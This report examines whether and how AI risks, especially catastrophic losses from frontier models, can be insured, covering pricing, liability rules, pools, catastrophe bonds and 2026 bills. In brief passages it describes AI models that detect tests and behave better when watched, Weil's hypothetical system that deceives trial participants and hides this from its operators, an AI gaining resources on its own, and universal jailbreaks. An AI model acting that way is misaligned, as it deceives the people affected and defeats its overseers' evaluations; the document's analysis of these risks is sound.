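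Some weaknesses could affect all providers. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards of many different models) and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Neither has yet caused a major loss. If one did, limiting an insurer's exposure to each provider would do little to contain the total loss, just as limiting exposure to each city would do little in a civil war.

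Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. To apply such an exclusion, an insurer would need logs detailed enough to determine whether the model or the customer's settings caused the loss. The exclusion would also leave customers without cover for a failure they can do little to prevent.

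Limits by provider don't help a frontier developer, because its own policy covers the shared model. The insurer can only decide how much it is willing to lose on that developer and offer no more coverage than that.

### Inspection, proof of cause and capacity

Inspection looks more promising. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), which nobody can do to a reactor. Such tests can reveal differences between developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, the results varied widely even though the models were similar in capability and age. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safeguards.

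However, reactor insurers have more leverage than AI insurers, because an American operator cannot run a plant without their cover. A frontier developer can refuse an intrusive inspection and go uninsured.

An insurer must also be able to tell whether the event it covers has happened. A missile strike on a ship is usually obvious, but AI's role in a loss may leave no visible sign. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware that exploits it. The victim and its insurer might never learn that AI was involved. If they did, they would still have to establish which model the attacker used and whether its developer was legally responsible.

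Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that crashes of self-driving cars are easier to identify and count. Munich Re's guarantees for AI tools also have a clear trigger, because the insurer and customer agree in advance on how to measure the error rate. No comparable measurement shows how much a model contributed to a terrorist attack.

The last requirement is capacity, the amount of cover insurers are willing to provide. Marine insurers can offer billions of dollars of cover for a single ship partly because the owners of thousands of other ships also pay premiums. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them each paid $40 million a year for $500 million of cover, insurers would collect $200 million a year. One event that exhausted all five policies would cost them $2.5 billion, or more than twelve years' premiums.

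Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. They estimate that the September 11 attacks cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars and COVID-19 about $20 trillion.

### AI against Berliner's criteria

In 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against the nine insurability criteria. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three and had trouble meeting five more. CSIS considers the lack of information the most serious failure, because an insurer that cannot see how customers use and control AI cannot charge for adverse selection or moral hazard.

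A single score for generative AI hides how much the risks differ. The table applies the criteria separately to routine mistakes and to catastrophes.

| Criterion | Routine mistakes by AI agents | Catastrophes caused by frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Strained: customers share models | Fails: no known rate, and some attackers act deliberately |
| Maximum possible loss | Met with ordinary limits | Met only with limits far below the damage |
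| Average loss | Met | Fails: a typical event would be enormous |
| Loss exposure | Met: many businesses use agents | Fails: there are few developers |
| Information | Strained: insurers can test agents but see little of their daily use | Fails: developers know far more than insurers |
| Premium | Strained: insurers are still learning what to charge | Strained: large developers can pay, but the price may not attract insurers |
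| Cover limits | Strained: adequate for small firms only | Fails: developers cannot buy enough |
| Public policy | Met | Strained: cover could weaken care |
| Law | Met | Met |

War and terrorism also fail many of these criteria, but each device makes up for only some of the failures. For example, cancellation at short notice makes it less important to know the yearly probability of war, but it does nothing about a shortage of buyers.

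Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting AI risks into four groups: those that insurers cover by name, those they may cover silently, those they exclude, and those that do not fit conventional private insurance. The last group contains three cases. An agent that can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages out is so easy to exploit that its owner needs better controls before buying insurance. A company that lies to investors about its use of AI commits deliberate wrongdoing, which insurers have long refused to cover. Only the dependence of many businesses on a few models calls for a new insurance arrangement.

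### Substitutes for a loss record

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers treat the results of model evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data". To turn a test score into a price, an insurer also needs to estimate how many attacks will occur and how much each success will cost. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction in 2 of 1,000 tests, it will receive 500 such instructions in a year, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is 0.002 × 500 × $200,000, or $200,000 a year. The test measures only the success rate. Criminals can raise that rate by inventing attacks that the testers did not try, and they can also attack more often.

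Red-teaming results are even harder to convert into a frequency, because the testers are trying to make the system fail. If they get instructions for a weapon after 300 hours of work, the insurer learns that the failure is possible, but not how many people will make the same effort or how many of them could build the weapon.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if agents can complete two-hour tasks when an annual policy begins, newer ones will be able to complete 16-hour tasks when it ends. Insurers can require new tests every quarter, but they also need the right to change the price or terms when the results change.

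New AI abilities can raise risks even for companies that do not use AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. An insurer that had priced a year of cyber cover in March could not have learned about this new risk by inspecting its customers.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. A model might misbehave once in 1,000 ordinary uses, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90 percent of tests, 10,000 trials will produce about one failure instead of ten, and the insurer will estimate a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more precise. Monitoring the model in ordinary use would help, but by then the insurer has already accepted the risk.

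Records of real incidents avoid that problem but have others. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, they settle many lawsuits privately, and an agent can produce wrong results for months without anyone noticing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, combined public sources into indices of AI incidents and AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent.

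Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the fall is real, premiums should not necessarily fall as much. If the average incident became five times as costly, the expected loss per use would be unchanged. Incidents do seem to be getting more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Experts can forecast events that have never happened, but their best-known AI forecasts don't estimate an insurer's losses. In 2024, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. If the risk is the same every year, that is 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year. An insurer needs the chance that a particular developer will owe more than a certain amount for harm covered by this year's policy. Experts could estimate that directly, as they did for terrorism models. But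 if such a liability arises only once in several decades, the insurer will need that long to learn which experts forecast it well. It could test them sooner on lawsuits and smaller incidents, though skill at forecasting those may not carry over to catastrophes.

Together, these substitutes could help insurers price common failures, especially if insurers compare test results with later claims. For catastrophes, they can help an insurer rank developers or refuse to cover a dangerous one, but they do not provide a reliable yearly probability of a catastrophe.

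### The lesson of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a leading critic of regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy researcher, say they think insurers will not make AI much safer, even if they can sell cover profitably. They base this on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to discover which security measures worked and then reward customers who adopted them.

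Old cyber insurance claims were a poor guide to new ones, because companies did not have to report many kinds of attack and attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set the encryption up properly. An insurer that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium.

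Insurers also failed to learn from their own claims. After an attack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use that record against the company in court. In those cases, the insurer pays the claim without learning which safeguard failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do worse, because AI systems are harder to assess and experts agree less about how to make them safe. They prefer regulations that require companies to test their systems and report incidents.

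Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring some controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that even a crude premium has a useful effect. If the premium rises with a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models, the developer has a reason to limit the scale of its activity, even if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer is careful.

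That is correct in principle, but the effect may be small. If a developer with $10 billion of revenue pays $40 million for a $500 million policy, and the premium grows in line with revenue, another $1 billion of revenue adds $4 million to the premium, or 0.4 percent of the added revenue. The premium also reflects losses only up to the policy limit. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss to society of $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million a year.

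Revenue is an especially poor measure for a developer that gives its weights away, which may earn little from a model that millions of people use. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should also reflect the amount of AI use. That would work for models run on a developer's own computers, but nobody can count every use of a model that people have downloaded.

Trout also replies that insurers can make cover conditional on precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces risk. An insurer might refuse to cover an agent that lacks protection against malicious instructions, just as cyber insurers refuse companies without multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff would answer that an insurer must still know which precautions work. This objection is weaker for simple controls whose effect is easy to check. An insurer doesn't need claims records to establish that an agent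 without permission to make payments cannot send $3 million to a scammer. The objection is stronger for measures meant to stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developer, because the model may pass a test only by recognising that it is being tested.

Anaesthesia provides evidence that insurers can learn which precautions work. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say that many regard the programme as a major cause, although medicine changed in other ways over those decades. However, anaesthesiologists had many similar accidents to study, and human bodies did not change from year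 to year, which made learning easier.

Much of the disagreement is about what insurance has to achieve. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices may keep insurers solvent, while Trout accepts that such prices give a developer little reason to take more care. Judging by cyber insurance, insurers could probably cover routine AI losses and stay solvent, but they would reward careful developers only if they could inspect them properly or require precautions that demonstrably work.

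### A $500 million policy

Based on conversations with insurers about covering frontier developers for catastrophes, Trout thinks a few large surplus-lines insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout expects cover for much more than $500 million to be unavailable.

A $500 million policy would thus cost $30 million to $50 million a year. At the 0.05 to 0.5 percent rates Trout reports as typical for cyber insurance, the same limit would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million. The AI price is high for a year's cover, but shipowners were paying about the same percentage for a single passage through Hormuz in September 2026.

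The premium formula shows what an insurer would have to believe to charge this much. As in the port example, investors want an 8 percent return on their capital, expenses take 20 percent of the premium, and any claim uses up the whole limit.

| Capital behind the policy | Yearly chance of a claim implied by $30 million | Yearly chance of a claim implied by $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.2% | 6.4% |
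| $250 million | 0.8% | 4% |
| $500 million | None: the price is too low | 0% |

The same $50 million premium could mean that the insurer expects a total loss every 16 years, or that it expects none and is charging only for capital and expenses. Someone who treated the premium as a forecast of AI disasters could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

One plausible combination is a best estimate of 1 percent, raised to 1.5 percent for ambiguity, with $250 million of capital. The premium is then ($7.5 million + $20 million) / 0.8, or about $34 million. But an insurer can hold half the limit as capital only if its other policies are unlikely to produce large losses at the same time. A failure that causes a developer a large loss might also cause claims on thousands of cyber and professional policies sold to the developer's customers. An insurer with many of those policies might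 need to hold the full $500 million as capital. The premium would rise to about $59 million, or 12 percent of the limit, which is above the range Trout heard.

This helps explain why supply could run out. The first insurers to join have room for the risk and can accept 6 to 10 percent. Further coverage has to come from insurers with less room or more exposure to the same models. If every insurer will risk at most $25 million on a developer, a $500 million policy needs 20 insurers and a $2 billion policy needs 80.

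The insurance industry as a whole has enough money. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond what they expect to owe, and $500 million is less than 0.05 percent of that. Airlines and nuclear operators can already buy policies with limits in the low billions. Large developers could also afford the premium, since $50 million is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But insurers are unwilling to risk more on a few buyers when they cannot estimate the losses and one event might hit several buyers at once.

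Trout's figures come from informal conversations about a product that hardly exists, so actual quotes could be quite different. The limit on supply could also rise. Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But that cover would be spread across many businesses, and their policies could exclude failures of the underlying model, which are what a frontier developer would need to insure against.

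### Harms that no payment can repair

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded $1 million per death, the total would be $1 trillion, nearly all the spare capital of American property and liability insurers. Even unlimited capacity would not make every AI disaster insurable, because money can support the victims' families but cannot compensate the dead.

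Insurers would never pay a claim for human extinction because nobody would be left to make one, so they have no financial reason to charge for the risk or require precautions against it. Insurance could reduce that risk only indirectly, when a precaution against an insurable disaster also makes extinction less likely. Securing a model against theft might be one such precaution.

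## Proposals for insuring catastrophic AI losses

Trout's conversations suggest that a frontier developer could buy at most about $500 million of catastrophe cover, far less than the damage a disaster could cause. Several proposals try to close this gap by changing who is liable, who must buy insurance, who supplies the money or who gathers the information insurers need.

Some of the people behind these proposals could profit from them. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although Trout wrote the two 2024 papers discussed below as an independent researcher. Daniel Reti, who co-wrote a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, runs a start-up that measures AI risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked on both the bond proposal and the report by Trout and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

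### Who should be liable

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules modelled on nuclear liability for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would be exclusive to the developer, so victims could not sue a hospital or power company that had used the model. It would also be capped at a fixed amount.

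Exclusive liability lets insurers offer the developer more cover. Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $125 million on one AI disaster. If courts could also hold a cloud provider and three users liable, the insurer might sell each of the five companies a $25 million policy. If only the developer can be liable, the insurer can offer it the whole $125 million.

The cap is the most disputed part. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that raising it far above a figure such as $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the nuclear model. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, so they can enforce safety even if operators do not bear the largest losses. Nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the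 worst outcomes.

Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits liability. A developer that can pay $60 billion loses the same amount whether a court awards $200 billion or $1 trillion. That is correct, but it weakens the argument about premiums. An insurer that sells this developer a $2 billion policy owes at most $2 billion under either award. A cap would greatly change the premium only if the law required insurance for the whole liability.

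Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation for victims' losses, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million.

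The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and American courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples. They also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks courts could change these rules but considers legislation more likely.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that juries' estimates of the chance of catastrophe would vary widely and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. A jury that put the chance at 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent would award $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

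A harder problem is that a dangerous system may not cause a smaller accident first. If the system in Weil's example had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to such a lawsuit, its developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Weil accepts that the method works poorly if these smaller accidents are rare. Developers might also learn to prevent them without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, therefore gives heavy weight to whether precautions against the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

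*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if the developer responsible for a loss cannot pay in full, the other developers should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as computing power and AI revenue. These figures measure a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a careful developer could owe as much as a careless one of similar size.

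Developers might take more risks if they expected rivals to share the cost. Friedman replies that rivals would normally pay nothing until the responsible developer had run out of money. Victims already bear the losses that a developer cannot pay, and they cannot monitor the developer as well as its competitors can.

Suppose a disaster does $500 billion of harm, there are five developers, and each can pay $60 billion. The table leaves out insurance.

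| Rule | What the responsible developer owes | What victims can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Trout, with a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| Weil | $500 billion | $60 billion |
| Friedman | $500 billion, with rivals covering what it cannot pay | $300 billion |

Trout's cap makes no difference to victims here because the developer runs out of money before reaching the cap. If the developer belonged to a company that could pay $400 billion, the cap would cost victims $200 billion. Combining the cap with Friedman's rule would reduce what victims collect from $300 billion to $200 billion.

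Friedman's rule recovers the most, but only by bankrupting four developers that did not cause the disaster. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting what each reactor contributes. If a similar cap limited each rival developer's share to $20 billion, victims would collect $140 billion. Weil points out that joint liability in general raises the largest payable loss less than tenfold, which is a small improvement if the harm runs to trillions of dollars.

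### Compulsory cover

Liability alone gives a judgment-proof developer little reason to buy insurance. Trout compares two ways of making cover compulsory.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
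| Exclusions | Allowed | Forbidden for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction and systemic failures of AI agents |
| Insurer | Any, including a captive | Highly rated, and not a captive owned by one developer |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Several surplus-lines insurers would compete for the business and wait for claims to show what they should charge. They would exclude catastrophes from coverage if the law let them. The largest companies would use their own captive insurers, which have little reason to challenge their owners.

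The narrow mandate covers the losses that ordinary policies leave out, but existing insurers would probably not supply a $2 billion limit. Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers. The developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do, and share any surplus. If they failed to form one, the government could set up a joint underwriting association and force insurance companies to cover the risk together. Trout expects the association to charge more, which would give developers a reason to form the mutual first.

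A mutual still has to raise capital. If five developers each need $2 billion of cover and pay 10 percent of that limit in annual premiums, the mutual collects $1 billion a year. One full claim would use up two years' premiums, and full claims from all five would use up ten years' premiums. In its early years the mutual would have to buy reinsurance or demand more money from its members after a loss. Those demands would work much like Friedman's shared liability, and members would face them just after a disaster had damaged the whole industry's business.

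Weil would also require insurance, with a limit that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. Trout's ban on captives would rule out self-insurance. If nobody will sell the cover, Weil is willing to let that stop the model, whereas Trout thinks that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. Trout's concern seems justified for a $2 billion requirement. Insurers might refuse that much cover to any developer, so their refusal would be weak evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

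Compulsory cover could also lead insurers to lobby for narrower liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against this, and cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. But a single AI insurer owned by a few powerful companies might have more influence than insurers had then.

### Industry pools and federal money

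Even a $2 billion policy would leave most of a large catastrophe uncovered. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for the rarest events. Private insurers are best at covering recurring losses, so the pool would probably be more useful for losses too large for them but too small to need federal money.

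The CSIS plan, which uses a sketch by Trout and colleagues, places an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars above about $500 million of private cover. The federal government would pay for losses above the pool. European countries finance nuclear liability in similar layers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed by several states.

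*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance the kinds of model failure that qualify, the minimum loss and the official who decides. It warns that litigation over whether an event qualifies could otherwise take up the programme's first decade.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for a national database of AI incidents before setting the backstop's terms. The data would help with common failures, but thousands of small incidents may reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe. Waiting also risks a gap like the one after September 11, when American property owners went 14 months without a backstop.

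Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to follow the path of American cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee is a subsidy even if the government never pays, and developers may take more risks because of it.

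Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, covering developers' liability for AI disasters in exchange for a fee on each training run above a set amount of computing power. If a model had a 0.01 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion. Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential disaster. The fee could still discourage developers from risking one, because they would pay it beforehand, like a tax.

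The government would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would answer a question and predict how the others would answer. The scoring method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts put a risk above 0.1 percent, but the group predicted that only 25 percent would, those who gave the high answer earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so each expects that view to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy if most others do the same.

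Developers have a reason to understate the risk because they pay the fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Most respondents would therefore have to be independent experts. Even then, the method rewards honest answers rather than accurate ones, so the resulting estimate could still be wrong.

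Trout also criticises the fees that American reactor operators paid for government cover, because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power and did not reward operators for taking care. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault, so the survey would have to distinguish between developers that train models of similar size.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate company to issue a catastrophe bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay investors a coupon each year. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damages.

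Reti and Weil assume the bonds would lose an expected 2 percent of their collateral a year. Investors would want a coupon that covers this loss and adds four to six times as much for bearing an uncertain risk, or 10 to 14 percent in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million in coverage. Trout thinks insurers might offer at least that much to a single developer, and they might charge less, at 6 to 10 percent. Reti and Weil think the bond market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

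The hardest part of designing a catastrophe bond for AI is defining what triggers a payout. A court award would match the developer's loss closely, but victims and investors might wait years for one. A measurable event would allow faster payment. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Such a trigger creates basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the loss. The bond would pay nothing if the model helped someone poison a city's water without seizing those resources, and investors could lose their money if it seized them but harmed nobody. A third kind of trigger uses total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over who was responsible but gives each developer less reason to take care.

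Reti and Weil expect bond prices to help reveal the risk, but those prices also depend on how much investors want to earn above the expected loss. A 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 4 percent if investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, and 1.7 percent if they want six times. They may want more for AI bonds because a disaster that triggered one would probably also push down technology shares. Even an exact figure for the expected loss would measure how often the trigger is likely to be met and would leave out damage above the bond's limit.

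Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less than developers do, so somebody must still assess the risk before the bond goes on sale. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger. Comparing developers would be more informative. If two developers issued bonds with the same terms and one had to pay 14 percent while the other paid 10, investors probably considered the first developer riskier.

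### Scenario data calls

Governments can help insurers estimate the size of a disaster without changing who pays for it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an AI version of the data call that the US Treasury has run under the terrorism programme since 2016. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate what they would owe and how much the government would pay.

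In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location of the crash and the types of buildings affected. All but the smallest must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. An outside organisation combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see any one company's exposure. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

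In an AI scenario, a flaw in a widely used model might corrupt its customers' payment records for a week. Each insurer would have to work out which policyholders use the model, which of their policies would pay and up to what limit. Many could not answer well in the first year because they do not know which models their policyholders use, but the data call would give them a reason to ask.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters, unlike an attack at one location, could be global and trigger one another. They argue that insurers can still reuse estimates for familiar kinds of damage, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, whether or not AI was the cause. This argument is convincing for a regional blackout, but less so for a disaster that stops courts and insurers from working.

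Like the Lloyd's scenarios, the data call would not show how likely the disaster is. It would also leave out uninsured damage, so a low total could mean either that the disaster would be mild or that most policies exclude it.

### A $20 billion loss

Lawmakers could combine several of these proposals. The table shows how a hypothetical tower of layers would apply to a $20 billion court award against one developer. Five developers take part and share the industry payment equally.

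| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | The responsible developer | $0.1 billion |
| $100 million to $500 million | Commercial insurers | $0.4 billion |
| $500 million to $2 billion | The developers' mutual | $1.5 billion |
| $2 billion to $2.5 billion | Catastrophe bond investors | $0.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion to $12.5 billion | All five developers, after the event | $10 billion |
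| $12.5 billion to $50 billion | The federal government | $7.5 billion |

If the bond's trigger is not met, the responsible developer has to pay that $500 million itself. The industry payment may also be slow, as under Price-Anderson. Each developer owes $2 billion, and if the law limits its payments to $400 million a year, victims must wait five years for the full amount.

The responsible developer pays its $100 million deductible and $2 billion of the industry payment, about a tenth of the loss. If the developer had only $5 billion, the tower would bring victims another $15 billion. But if it could have paid the full $20 billion, the tower would save it almost $18 billion and weaken its reason to take care. Friedman's rule that the responsible developer must spend all its own money first would remove this subsidy. Friedman also suggests a milder version, which would treat rivals' payments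 as loans to the developer. The government could recover its $7.5 billion in the same way.

Compulsory cover would be hardest on small developers. At a premium of 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 40 percent for one with $500 million. Trout suggests that the required limit could rise with a developer's activity, and argues that banning captives protects competition because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and leave the others without a market. The founders of a mutual could still set entry conditions that a new competitor could not meet. Friedman's proposed antitrust exemption for safety agreements could make such conditions harder to challenge, so a regulator would need to supervise the mutual's prices and membership rules.

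Insurance could also become an excuse not to regulate AI directly. Trout shares this concern but points out that private rules can lead to public ones, as when American insurers lobbied the government to require airbags. Weil prefers liability to detailed regulation because developers know more than regulators about how to reduce the risk. But Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with harms that nobody can successfully sue over, such as election interference. Developers may also need government help to stop foreign states from stealing their models. Insurance would not remove the need for rules in these cases.

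If the award were $1 trillion, the tower would pay $50 billion, or 5 percent. Weil's punitive damages and Trout's fee for training runs are the only proposals here designed to charge developers in advance for losses too large for anyone to pay. Both need an estimate of how likely such a loss is, and insurers don't have one.

### Bills in 2026

The 2026 bills that CSIS describes mainly change who gathers information. None would require catastrophe insurance, create an industry pool or set up a federal backstop for AI. Connecticut passed a law in June that lets the state license up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety goals set by the state. The voluntary pilot begins in July 2027, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. In Congress, a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier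 developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose their own verifiers. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also stands to lose money. CSIS replies that a public authority would license the verifiers, and that insurers could use their findings. Fathom, which paid for the CSIS research, developed the idea of these verifiers. Weil's argument is stronger if policy limits are high, because an insurer loses nothing beyond its limit.

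The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states released in July, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. It would not cap their liability or require them to buy insurance. Businesses that only use a model would not be liable under the act, but victims could still sue them under other laws, so the developer's liability would not be exclusive. Developers that helped build the same model would be jointly liable, but unrelated rivals would owe nothing.

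Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Weil responds to critics of strict liability by arguing that it discourages innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

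An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If ordinary carelessness led to 100 deaths, a developer that had published its reports could owe the victims nothing and would have little reason to insure against such claims. OpenAI backed the bill in April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the bill among state laws enacted by August 3.
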